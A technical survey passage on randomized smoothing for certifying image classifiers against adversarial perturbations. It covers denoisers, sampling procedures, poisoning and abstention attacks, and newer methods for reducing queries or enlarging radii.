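Transformers do not necessarily suit smoothing better than convolutional networks do. Carlini and colleagues compared the two more carefully on CIFAR-10, placing a classifier of each kind behind the same denoiser. One was a Wide-ResNet, a convolutional network with 36 million parameters, trained only on CIFAR-10. The other was a ViT, a Transformer with 87 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs. They then fine-tuned both on the denoiser's output so that each could adapt to it.

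| Classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| ViT | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| ViT, fine-tuned | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the ViT leads the Wide-ResNet by 7.3 points at radius 0.5. After fine-tuning, it leads by only 1.7 points at that radius, and the Wide-ResNet is ahead at the two larger radii. Most of the original gap therefore came from how accurately each classifier labelled restored images, as Carlini and colleagues also conclude. Convolution itself was not the obstacle, because fine-tuning removed most of the gap without changing the Wide-ResNet's architecture.

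A second experiment supports the same conclusion without changing either classifier. Carlini and colleagues replaced the single run of the diffusion model with a more advanced 35-run procedure that adds no fresh noise along the way. At σ = 1.0, the Wide-ResNet's accuracy on restored images rose from 35.8% to 53.8%, and the ViT's from 50.8% to 54.0%. Improving the restored images thus nearly eliminated the 15-point gap between the classifiers. These are plain accuracies, not certified ones, and the procedure would require 35 times as much denoiser computation for each vote.

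Neither experiment shows why the ViT was more tolerant in the first place. It differs from the Wide-ResNet in architecture, size and training data, and any of these could help it classify blurry images. Separating their effects would require at least two more classifiers: a Wide-ResNet also trained on ImageNet-21k and a ViT trained only on CIFAR-10.

Some evidence suggests that the extra data and stronger classifiers matter a good deal. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) tested diffusion denoising on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with small convolutional classifiers and no additional training data. Denoising certified 30.7% at radius 0.5, slightly less than the 31.5% for one form of noise training, whereas with ready-made models it had held a large lead on full-size ImageNet. The test changed the classifier's size and its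 data together, so it can't show which mattered more.

A classifier's architecture is a weak predictor of its certified radius. A more direct test is to add noise to some held-out images, restore them with the intended denoiser and count how many the classifier still labels correctly, which requires only query access. If the result is poor, a user who can access the classifier's parameters can fine-tune it on restored images. Without that access, the only options are to look for a better denoiser or a different classifier.

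### The denoiser has to suit the data

Denoised smoothing removes the need for a classifier that can handle noise itself, but it requires a denoiser trained on images like those it will process. A denoiser trained on photographs of animals and vehicles uses the textures it has learned, such as fur and metal, to estimate what lies under the noise. Given a satellite image or a microscope slide, it may fill in the wrong kind of detail. The proof still holds in that case, but the classifier's votes agree less often, so the certified radius shrinks or disappears.

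Choi and colleagues tried to avoid this by using a text-to-image model, which has learned from a very wide range of pictures. Many such models, including Stable Diffusion, are unsuitable because they remove noise from a compressed representation of the image, while smoothing adds noise to the pixels. The researchers therefore chose a model that works directly on pixels and used the part that enlarges small pictures. They reasoned that this part tends to reconstruct what is there and is less likely to invent something new.

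That part takes two inputs, a noisy large image and an enlarged small one with some noise added. Choi and colleagues use the same noisy image for both, and they set the noise level given to the model for the second input higher than it really is. The substitute has fine detail that an enlarged small image would mostly lack, and overstating the noise makes the model rely less on that detail. At σ = 0.5, overstating the noise raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 16.4% to 29.2%.

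The classifier in these experiments was CLIP, which matches images to written descriptions and so can classify pictures into categories named in words. On ImageNet, the general denoiser gave 29.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, almost the same as the 30.2% from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet itself. Fine-tuning both the denoiser and CLIP on a few example pictures generated from the class names raised the figure to 34.2%. This fine-tuning uses no real training images, but it requires gradients through the classifier.

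Results were much worse on specialized images. At radius 0.5, the adapted system's certified accuracy was 4% on photographs of crop diseases, 11% on satellite images and 6% on pictures of skin lesions. Low certified accuracy is expected here because CLIP is weak on these tasks even without an attack, with accuracies of 21%, 43% and 27%. But certified accuracy was also low relative to ordinary accuracy. Across eight more common image collections, average certified accuracy was 63% of CLIP's ordinary accuracy, while on the three specialized ones it was between 21% and 26%. One likely reason is that the denoising was unsuitable for these images. Another is that when a classifier is barely right on clean images, any loss of detail can easily change its answer.

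Chen and colleagues drop the separate classifier and use a diffusion model that accepts a class name as a hint. To classify a noisy image, they have the model reconstruct it at many noise levels with each class as the hint, and choose the class whose reconstructions fit best. This method reached 70.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 without extra training data, higher than all four ResNet and ViT results in the table. On the reduced ImageNet images it reached 38.3%, compared with 30.7% for a diffusion denoiser with a small classifier.

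The method takes a great deal of computation. In the best CIFAR-10 version, each vote requires comparing ten classes at 1,000 noise levels, and Chen and colleagues took 10,000 votes per image. The method also works only with one particular kind of model, so it doesn't help someone who has to certify an existing classifier.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also act earlier, while the classifier is being prepared, by data poisoning, which means altering some of the examples from which a model will learn. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2021) presents such an attack against certified radii. The attacker chooses one class and alters training images too faintly for anyone to notice, leaving all the labels correct. An optimization procedure selects the changes so that a network trained on the altered data will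 have small certified radii for the chosen class.

The attack reduced the mean certified radius of the chosen class by more than 30% on both the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST and CIFAR-10. It worked against plain noise training and two of its stronger variants. The altered data also worked when the victim used a different architecture or training method from the one the attacker had planned for.

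The smaller radii are still correct for the poisoned network, because the theorem holds for any base classifier f. A user who computes them sees only that the vote is unusually close on inputs from one class, which could equally well mean that the class is hard to recognize under noise. In denoised smoothing, the same concern applies to the denoiser, since it is part of f and often comes from a different developer who trained it on different data.

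## Running the certification with queries alone

Even when f keeps its answers under noise, the user still has to estimate p_A, the probability that f returns its top label under that noise. Anyone who can submit inputs to f can do this by sampling. Cohen and colleagues gave two procedures for this. PREDICT returns g's label for an input, and CERTIFY returns a label and a radius. Both use only the labels that f returns, and both can abstain.

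### PREDICT and CERTIFY

PREDICT runs f on n noisy copies of the input and compares the counts of the two most frequent labels. It computes how probable a split at least this uneven would be if the two labels were equally likely. If that probability is at most α, the failure probability the user has chosen, PREDICT returns the leading label. Otherwise it abstains. At the usual α of 0.001, if only two labels appear, the leading label needs 67 votes with 100 copies and about 52% of the votes with 10,000.

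CERTIFY has four steps:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies (100 in the 2019 experiments) and note the most frequent label.
2. Run f on a large number n of fresh noisy copies (100,000 in those experiments) and count how many get that label.
3. Use the count to compute a lower bound on the label's probability.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

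The lower bound comes from a 1934 method by Clopper and Pearson. If k of the n copies got the label, the bound is the label probability at which a count of k or more would occur with a chance of exactly α. At any smaller label probability, the chance of a count that high would be less than α.

Suppose that σ is 0.5, α is 0.001, and 99,000 of 100,000 copies get the top label. The lower bound is then about 0.989. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, so the certified radius is about 1.15. If the user knew that p_A was exactly 0.99, the radius would be 1.16, so the uncertainty from sampling reduces the radius only slightly here.

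The second step needs fresh copies because choosing the leader and measuring its lead on the same votes exaggerates the lead. If a base classifier returns A and B with equal probability, no positive radius is justified. With n = 10 and α = 0.001, however, a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of 0.501, just enough for a certificate. If the user chose A beforehand, the probability that all ten copies come out as A is 1 in 1,024, which is within α. If the user instead certifies whichever label won the ten votes, a unanimous vote for either label produces a false certificate, so the failure probability doubles to 2 in 1,024, which is more than α allows. PREDICT can use one set of copies because its test already accounts for a large lead by either label.

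A wrong guess in the first step is harmless. If A has 55% of the vote and B has 45%, B will lead among the first 100 copies about 13% of the time. CERTIFY then computes a lower bound on B's share of the vote, which is almost always below one half, so it abstains. Using separate samples for the guess and the bound remains standard. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) does this to certify perceptual hashes, which are image fingerprints that still match after small edits.

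### What the failure probability covers

α is the chance, over the random noise, that CERTIFY returns a radius that the theorem does not support for the input in question. Using fewer copies does not raise this chance. It lowers the bound on p_A, so the user gets a smaller radius or an abstention.

A stricter α shrinks the certified radius only slightly. In the example above, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius from 1.145 to 1.135. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α.

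The guarantee applies to each input separately. Someone who certifies 10,000 images at α = 0.001 should allow for up to ten wrong certificates on average, without knowing which ones. Published certified accuracies usually aren't corrected for this. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction and found that it made a negligible difference. For 500 test images and a reported accuracy of 49%, their formula gives a lower bound of about 48%, with 99.9% confidence.

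Deployment adds a second source of error. CERTIFY's radius applies to g, the ideal smoothed classifier, but the deployed system has to run PREDICT on each incoming image, and PREDICT also returns a wrong label with probability up to α. If an attacker later alters a certified image within the radius, the two probabilities of failure add up to at most 0.2%.

### How many copies a radius needs

Even a perfect vote gives only a limited radius. If f returns a label with probability p, all n copies get that label with probability pⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson bound after a unanimous vote is the p for which pⁿ = α, which is α^(1/n). The largest radius that CERTIFY can return is therefore

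R_max = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

The table gives this ceiling at α = 0.001, along with the radius for a 99% vote at σ = 0.5:

| Copies (n) | Ceiling | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Radius for a 99% vote at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 | 1.11 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 | 1.15 |

Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous copies (Cohen and colleagues give a rougher figure of 100,000), and 5σ takes about 24 million. Ruling out a share q of other labels takes about 6.9/q unanimous copies. The number grows so fast because the share that the theorem allows shrinks very quickly as the radius grows, and is only about 3 in 100,000 at 4σ.

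For a 99% vote, going from 100 copies to 1,000 adds 0.32 to the radius, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds only 0.04. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies how much radius is lost by using fewer copies. It uses an approximation from the central limit theorem, under which the error in the estimated vote shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of copies, so halving the error takes four times as many. The approximation is useful for planning, but it is inaccurate when the vote is nearly unanimous, and the certificate still needs an exact bound.

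None of these numbers depends on the architecture, but the time needed to classify each noisy copy depends on the model, so a user without parameter access will wait longer for a certificate when the model is slower.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a single graphics card to certify an ImageNet image with a ResNet-50, and 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image. At that speed, the 500 ImageNet images they tested would take about 15 hours, and the full validation set of 50,000 would take two months. Hardware has improved since then, but base classifiers have also grown. Sun and colleagues, for example, took 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image to classify only a tenth as many copies as Cohen and colleagues did.

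### Abstentions and how an attacker can cause them

Prediction is much cheaper than certification. With 100 copies, PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image. Cohen and colleagues measured how often it abstained at σ = 0.25:

| Copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Using 10,000 copies instead of 100 reduced abstentions by 11 percentage points, of which four became correct answers and seven became wrong ones. On ordinary images, a user therefore loses little accuracy by using 100 copies, because g would have labelled most of the abstained images wrongly anyway.

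An attacker can make abstentions much more common while staying within the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 1.16, but a perturbation of length 1.0 can lower the top class's share of the vote to 63% for the worst-case f. PREDICT with 100 copies needs 67 votes, so in that case it abstains about 78% of the time.

More copies narrow the range of perturbations that can make PREDICT abstain. With 100 copies, PREDICT returns the right label over 99% of the time for perturbations shorter than about 0.74, and with 10,000 copies, for those shorter than about 1.12. A user who certifies with 100,000 copies and then predicts with 100 therefore gets reliable answers over a noticeably shorter distance than the certificate states. If a person reviews the images on which PREDICT abstains, the attacker has only created extra work, but if the system lets those images through, the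 attack succeeds.

### What query access has to include

The user must be able to submit the noisy copies, and to add the noise to the same version of the input that the attacker can change. The service can still round pixel values, clip them to the allowed range or resize the image, because these steps come after the noise and count as part of f. But if a sealed camera photographs a scene and labels it internally, the user cannot add noise to the image, even if the label is visible.

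The user must also count an outcome for every noisy copy, even when the service returns an error or declines to answer because the image is too noisy. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) found that the published code of an earlier method, AuditVotes, wrongly left some copies out. The code discarded low-confidence predictions and then divided by the number that remained. This estimates the probability that f returns the label given that it is confident, but the proof requires the probability that f is confident and returns the label.

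The radius can depend heavily on whether discarded copies are counted. Suppose σ is 0.5, the program discards 40,000 of 100,000 copies, and 59,400 of the remaining 60,000 get the same label. Dividing by 60,000 gives a vote of 99% and a radius of 1.14, which no version of the theorem supports. Dividing by 100,000 gives 59.4% and a radius of 0.11. If the classifier picks the most frequent label among the confident answers, the general formula allows a radius of up to 0.69 by treating discarded copies as a separate outcome.

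The model f must also stay the same. If the owner of a service replaces it, certificates for the old model don't apply to the new one, and outside users may not learn of the change. The model may give random answers, provided that it answers each call independently.

Finally, the owner must permit enough queries, and the user must be able to afford them. When Salman and colleagues certified four commercial vision services, their budget limited them to 100 copies per image. At an assumed price of $1 per 1,000 calls, a certificate from 100,000 copies would cost $100 per image, and each later prediction from 100 copies would cost ten cents. A small budget or a limit on the number of calls caps the radius that can be certified.

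### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

A fixed n of 100,000 is often wasteful. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that ten copies may be enough to show that an image cannot be certified. For other images, 100,000 copies may fall just short. The user cannot then draw more and test again, because the first test has already used up the whole failure probability, and each further test is another chance to mistake a lucky run of votes for a real majority.

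A confidence sequence solves this by giving a new bound as the copies come in, with a probability of at most α that any of the bounds is ever wrong. The user can then stop at any time. One way to build one is to update the bound only after 2, 4, 8, 16 copies and so on, and to allow failure probabilities of α/2, α/6, α/12, α/20 and so on at these updates. These probabilities never add up to more than α, however long the sampling continues.

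Voráček's other construction uses an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each vote. For any candidate value p of the label's probability, the odds make the game fair if p is the true value. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching $1,000 is at most one in a thousand, so if the gambler reaches $1,000, the user can rule out that value of p at α = 0.001. A short calculation after each vote covers all values of p at once.

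Both methods work best when the user wants a yes-or-no answer at a fixed radius. At σ = 1, a radius of 0.5 requires a vote above 69%. An image with a 95% or 30% vote needs few copies, and only votes close to 69% need many. On CIFAR-10, the betting method used an average of 531 copies to decide radius 0.5 and 2,130 to decide radius 2. An earlier adaptive method, which tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000 copies, used an average of 1,976 and 4,623. The saving varied between models. With a retrained network, the betting method saved 47% of the copies at radius 0.5 but only 17% at radius 2.

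Measuring the vote precisely still takes many queries. Narrowing p_A to an interval of width 0.01 took about 200,000 noisy copies on average, so someone who wants the largest possible radius for each image gains much less than someone checking one fixed radius.

Voráček also improves the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is slightly too cautious because a count can take only n + 1 values. The improved version draws a random number W between 0 and 1, and after a unanimous vote the bound becomes (α/W)^(1/n). With 100 copies and W = 0.5, the largest certifiable radius rises from 1.50σ to 1.55σ. The new bound is never lower than the old one and uses the full failure probability α. But the same votes can now produce different radii, and a user who redraws W until the result looks good loses the guarantee.

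A larger gain comes from bounding the runner-up's probability as well and using the general formula for the radius. This means splitting α between the two bounds, which loosens them only slightly. In Voráček's CIFAR-10 test at σ = 1, this method raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61 without extra queries.

Other methods use fewer samples for easy inputs or reuse results from a closely related classifier. *RRISE* (2026) reviews these and concludes that certification still relies on computationally intensive sampling for each input, which makes it hard to use where answers must come quickly.

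### Replacing most of the sampling with one pass

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a way to reduce the number of queries much further, but with a weaker guarantee. Their proxy certificate runs the model on a single noisy copy of the input and accepts the input if the score for the predicted label exceeds a threshold, and the only difficulty is setting that threshold.

To set the proxy's threshold, the user collects a few hundred unlabelled inputs like those the system will receive and runs the full certificate on each. The user then adds noise to each input once and finds the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves an input that the full certificate rejected. An attacker can alter an input to make approval more likely, but the smoothing theorem limits the increase. With σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, an attacker can raise an approval rate of 2.7% to at most 5%. A user who tolerates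 5% false approvals under attack therefore sets the threshold for 2.7% on clean inputs.

For ImageNet with a noise-trained ResNet-50, σ = 0.5 and a tolerance of 5%, the results were:

| Radius | Certified by full smoothing | Approved by the proxy | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.11% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 64.91% | 46.29% | 1.25% |
| 0.50 | 54.65% | 29.01% | 0.26% |
| 0.75 | 45.54% | none | – |

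These percentages are shares of all images, whether or not the label was correct. At radius 0.14, the proxy reduced the passes needed for certification from 1,950 to one. The label still requires a vote over 50 copies, so the total fell from 2,000 passes to 51, a factor of 39.

The proxy quickly becomes less effective as the radius grows because the permitted rate on clean inputs shrinks, from 0.41% at radius 0.5 to about 0.08% at radius 0.75. Establishing the lower rate would take around 1,200 calibration inputs, and Zargarbashi and colleagues used between 200 and 500. However, a version with 20,000 noisy copies per calibration input reached radius 0.75 for a vision transformer behind a denoiser, where it approved 38.9% of images, compared with 59.8% for full smoothing.

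The 5% limit is an average over inputs and possible calibration sets. A proxy approval means only that an image passed a test that seldom passes unsafe images overall, whereas an ordinary certificate establishes that the particular image is safe, with a small chance of sampling error. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, about 6% of approvals were false on average, but the rate was 12% for cats and deer and under 4% for ships. An attacker who can choose the target would therefore favor classes with high rates, such as cats. The guarantee also assumes that clean inputs continue to come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

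Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the proxy for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets. It can also serve as a first filter, with the full certificate run only on the inputs that the proxy rejects. At radius 0.14, this combination took an average of 829 passes and approved 72.35% of images. That is 2.29 points more than full smoothing certified, and the excess consists entirely of false approvals. At radius 0.5, the filter made the process only 1.3 times faster.

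The proxy also needs slightly more access than CERTIFY does. It compares a class score with a threshold, so it cannot work with a service that returns only a label.

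## Using knowledge of the model's internals to certify more

The votes under one kind of noise are not enough to certify a larger radius than the 2019 theorem gives. To certify more for the same classifier, a user needs a fact about f that rules out the theorem's worst case, a half-space classifier. Querying f under a second kind of noise can provide one without any new access to the model. Other methods use f's class scores, gradients or weights, so they lose some of smoothing's independence from the model.

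### A second kind of noise

In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) count f's votes under two kinds of noise around the same image. (This is a different group from the one behind the 2018 bound.) The first is the noise that defines the smoothed classifier, and it gives the top label's share, p_A. The second noise gives another share, q_A, and is used only to compute the certificate.

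The search for the worst f now has an extra condition. For a perturbation δ, it minimizes

P(f(x + δ + z) = c_A)

over all functions f that return c_A with probability p_A under the first noise and q_A under the second. The solution returns c_A wherever the density of the shifted cloud is below a weighted sum of the two original densities. A numerical search finds the two weights that reproduce p_A and q_A.

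For example, suppose f correctly labels 60% of the Gaussian copies of an ImageNet image, and the second noise consists of only the shorter half of the noise vectors. A half-space containing 60% of all the copies would also contain about 60% of those made with the shorter vectors, because short and long vectors differ in length by less than one percent. If f labels all of those copies correctly, the region where it is right can't be that half-space. All its mistakes must be on the copies made with the longer vectors, and it labels only 20% of those correctly.

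Earlier researchers had instead added an estimate of how steeply the vote changes around the image. Li and colleagues report that this takes many samples and only slightly increases what can be certified.

### Growth with the size of the image

Li and colleagues prove that double sampling can certify an ℓ2 radius that grows with √d, where d is the number of input values. They assume a property they call concentration, which means that f is right on every noisy copy whose noise is shorter than some length T, apart from a set of probability zero, and that a fixed share of Gaussian noise is that short. The certified radius is then at least 0.02σ√d for large enough d. At σ = 0.5, this is 3.9 for a 224 by 224 colour image. Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of 2.6 grey levels for an image of any size.

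This is consistent with the limits that Blum and colleagues proved for ℓ∞ certification, which apply to noise that has to protect every possible f. Concentration excludes most such f.

The proof needs noise whose length varies. Ordinary Gaussian noise on such an image has a length of about 194 and rarely differs from that by more than 1, so T must also be close to 194. Li and colleagues smooth with a generalized Gaussian instead, whose density is proportional to

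‖z‖^(−2k) · exp(−‖z‖²/(2σ′²)),

with σ′ chosen to keep the average squared length at σ²d. Their ImageNet setting has k = d/2 − 4, which gives lengths that average 188 with a standard deviation of about 48. The squared lengths are skewed, and their median is only about 92% of their average. More than half of the noise vectors are therefore comfortably shorter than T.

Shifting the image by δ adds about ‖δ‖² to a noisy copy's squared distance from the original image, because random noise is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. More than half of the noisy copies stay within T, where f is right, as long as ‖δ‖² is less than about 8% of σ²d, so the maximum length of δ is a fixed multiple of σ√d.

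Taken literally, the assumption fails for almost any useful classifier. Two photographs whose pixel values typically differ by 0.3 are about 116 apart, well within 194. If f gives a different label to the second photograph and a small region around it, it makes mistakes within T with positive probability. That probability is far too small for sampling to detect, so f can appear perfectly concentrated in a test and still violate the theorem's condition.

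Sampling also directly limits the √d growth. If 50,000 copies under the second noise all get the right label, the user can conclude only that q_A is at least 99.985%. With Gaussian noise, a region that holds the remaining 0.015% of the cloud can hold half the cloud after a shift of 3.6σ, regardless of image size. In simulations, Li and colleagues also found that sampling error quickly suppresses the √d growth, although double sampling keeps some advantage.

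Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, tested the assumption indirectly by changing the exponent 2 in the generalized Gaussian. If concentration holds, the theory favours smaller exponents. On real classifiers larger exponents did better, which they attribute to imperfect concentration. Ordinary Gaussian noise did better still. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet with 100,000 copies per image and the best σ at each radius:

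| Noise and method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Gaussian, one count | 47% | 33% | 14% | 4% |
| Generalized Gaussian, double sampling | 48% | 35% | 19% | 6% |
| Gaussian, one count (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Gaussian, double sampling | 52% | 38% | 22% | 11% |

The first two rows come from Li and colleagues, the third from Cohen and colleagues and the last from Shu and colleagues. Double sampling helps with generalized noise, but the result matches plain 2019 smoothing only at radius 2 and is worse at the other radii. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise with strong training does as well as their method or slightly better. They also prove that √d growth is impossible with ordinary Gaussian noise, so the √d theorem cannot apply to the noise that works best in practice.

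The modest gain seems reliable. For a noise-trained CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0, Li and colleagues report that double sampling raised certified accuracy from 17.1% to 20.3%, and *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2023) obtained 20.2%. The method uses only the model's predicted labels and splits the usual number of queries between the two kinds of noise, so it still needs only query access, as standard smoothing does.

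### Scores that vary less than votes

A vote records only the top-scoring class on each noisy copy and discards the scores. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) averages the scores instead, because they can vary less than votes from copy to copy, which makes their average easier to estimate.

The link to the Lipschitz constant comes from the Gaussian Poincaré inequality. For a differentiable function h of Gaussian noise Z with standard deviation σ, it states that

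Var[h(Z)] ≤ σ² · E‖∇h(Z)‖².

If h has Lipschitz constant L, its gradient is never longer than L, so the variance is at most σ²L². A linear function reaches this limit because its gradient has the same length everywhere. With σ = 0.25 and L = 0.4, the variance of a score is at most 0.01. An evenly split vote has a variance of 0.25. The bound gives no useful limit for votes, because a vote jumps between 0 and 1 and so has no finite L.

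To benefit from low variance, the user needs a confidence bound that takes variance into account. Delattre and colleagues use the empirical Bernstein inequality. With probability at least 1 − α, the true average of n scores between 0 and 1 is no further below the measured one than

√(2S·ln(2/α)/n) + 7·ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)),

where S is the variance measured in the sample. With 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, this margin is about 0.006 if S is 0.01 and 0.021 if S is 0.25. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance, gives about 0.02 in both cases.

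L does not appear in the Bernstein bound. It explains why the variance might be small, but the user measures the variance and so doesn't have to compute L, which is NP-hard to do exactly for common networks. The method therefore needs the scores for every class but no access to the weights.

Averaging scores can also do worse than voting. If f gives the correct class a score of 0.6 on every copy, the vote is unanimous but the average is only 0.6. Delattre and colleagues try three ways of turning the network's raw outputs into scores, including the ordinary vote, with 50 settings for each. They choose the combination that gives the largest radius on a small first sample, then compute the certificate from a fresh sample.

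They tested this on the diffusion denoiser and Transformer classifier of Carlini and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 58.3% to 60.2% at radius 0.5 and from 29.9% to 32.4% at radius 1.0. On ImageNet it rose from 69.6% to 69.8% at radius 0.5, from 51.6% to 53.9% at radius 1.0 and from 25.5% to 27.4% at radius 2.0. Certifying an ImageNet image took 7.0 seconds instead of 6.5.

Some of this gain may arise simply because the new method bounds the runner-up separately and uses the general formula for the radius, which helps most under heavy noise. Delattre and colleagues' largest gains, such as a rise from 33% to 43% on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 and radius 0.5, also come under heavy noise, so the two effects are hard to separate.

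A more serious problem is that the system chooses the scoring method separately for each input. Suppose f scores A at 0.55 and B at 0.45 on 60% of the copies, and A at 0.05 and B at 0.95 on the rest. A wins the vote by 60% to 40%, but B has the higher average score, 0.65 against 0.35. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier that the system selected at x. At x + δ the system may select a different one, which may return a different label even if δ is within the radius. Súkeník and colleagues found the same flaw in methods that choose σ separately for each input. Fixing one scoring method in advance for all inputs would remove the flaw but probably lose part of the gain.

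Delattre and colleagues also have a result that does use L. If a score between 0 and 1 has Lipschitz constant L, its average over noisy copies has a constant of at most

L · P(|Z| < 1/(2Lσ)),

where Z is now a single Gaussian number with standard deviation 1. This is smaller than L, and also smaller than the limit 1/(σ√(2π)) that smoothing alone provides. At the best σ it is 21% smaller than either, so the radius is about a quarter larger.

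For a CIFAR-10 network built to have a Lipschitz constant L of 5, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 27% using L alone, 28% using smoothing alone and 39% using both. The figure for smoothing alone could have been higher, because this comparison used a simpler radius formula without Φ⁻¹. Applying the result requires knowing L, which in practice means designing the network around it.

### Replacing the noisy copies with a linear approximation

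Lin and colleagues go much further into the model. Their method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, tries to calculate how noise would affect the network without running the network on noisy images. For each image, it does the following:

1. Run the network once and keep the features φ(x), the numbers that enter its last layer.
2. Compute the Jacobian J, a matrix of derivatives that shows how each feature changes with each pixel value.
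3. Treat the network as linear around the image, so that φ(x + z) ≈ φ(x) + Jz. Gaussian noise on the pixels then produces approximately Gaussian noise on the class scores, with a mean and covariance that follow from J and the last-layer weights.
4. Replace this Gaussian with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1.
5. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the top class has the highest probability, and put the Clopper–Pearson bound into the usual radius formula.

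The calculation also includes an estimate of the uncertainty in the last-layer weights, which requires second derivatives of the training loss. The user therefore needs the features, their Jacobian, the last-layer weights and a covariance matrix that normally comes from the training data.

In return, each sample requires drawing a short list of random numbers instead of running the network. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, certifying a CIFAR-10 image with the small network SqueezeNet took 1.4 seconds instead of 691, a 494-fold speedup. With ShuffleNet, the speedup was 267-fold. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor, the speedups were 28-fold and 33-fold. On a data-centre processor, certifying an ImageNet image took 10.8 seconds instead of 123.5.

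Lin and colleagues defend the certificate's validity in two steps. First, the Clopper–Pearson bound correctly accounts for the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution. Second, they prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the distribution it replaces, which comes from converting Gaussian scores into probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a measure of how much they differ, is at most a constant times the size of the score covariance, plus smaller terms. Lin and colleagues argue that this covariance is small in the cases that matter most for certification.

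The method does not reduce the certified radius to account for divergence between the two distributions, though even a small divergence would require it. By a standard inequality, a KL divergence of 0.02 allows the probability of an event to differ by up to 0.1 between them. A calculated p_A of 0.99 would then guarantee only 0.89, and the radius at σ = 0.5 would fall from 1.16 to 0.61.

The larger gap is in step 3, which the theorem doesn't cover. The linear approximation is reliable for small changes to the image, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28, roughly half the maximum possible distance between two CIFAR-10 images (about 55). For example, a classifier could return A within a distance of 1 from an image and B everywhere beyond, with scores that are flat near the image. Its derivatives there are zero, so under the linear approximation every noisy copy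 gets A, when almost every copy actually gets B. A lower bound on the approximate probability is therefore not necessarily a lower bound on p_A.

Lin and colleagues' own results suggest that this happens in practice. On CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.5 and a network trained without noise, ordinary sampling found a majority for the correct label on only 8.4% of the images. Their method certified 75.2% at radius 1.0, which requires p_A to be at least 97.7%. For about two thirds of the images, then, its certificates require a nearly unanimous vote, but 100,000 noisy copies did not show even a majority, a difference too large for sampling error to explain.

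Noise training also slightly lowered the new method's results, although it raised the accuracy found by sampling from 8.4% to 63.4%. Lin and colleagues explain that noise training makes the approximation fit the scores less well.

The 2019 theorem doesn't justify the certificate even for a different classifier, the one that returns the class favoured by the Dirichlet distribution. The theorem covers the average of one fixed f over noise, but this method builds a new linear approximation at every image, so the results at x and x + δ come from two different functions. The experiments also don't include attacks within the claimed radii, which would directly test for false certificates.

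The method may still be useful for guessing which images are worth certifying by sampling. To provide a certificate, it would need a bound on how far the network departs from its linear approximation over the whole range of the noise, and that bound would depend heavily on the architecture.

### Networks with a small Lipschitz constant

Smoothing may be unnecessary if the developer designs the network for certification. LipNeXt, by Hu and colleagues, is one such network. Its weight matrices must stay orthogonal, which an ordinary training step would not ensure. Each step therefore multiplies the matrices by small rotations, computed from the first few terms of a series. This approximation leaves small errors, so once per pass through the training data, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

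The network also needs a way to combine information from different parts of an image. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves distances only if all it does is shift the image and possibly reverse its sign. They therefore drop convolutions and shift some features by one position in each direction. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85% to 62%.

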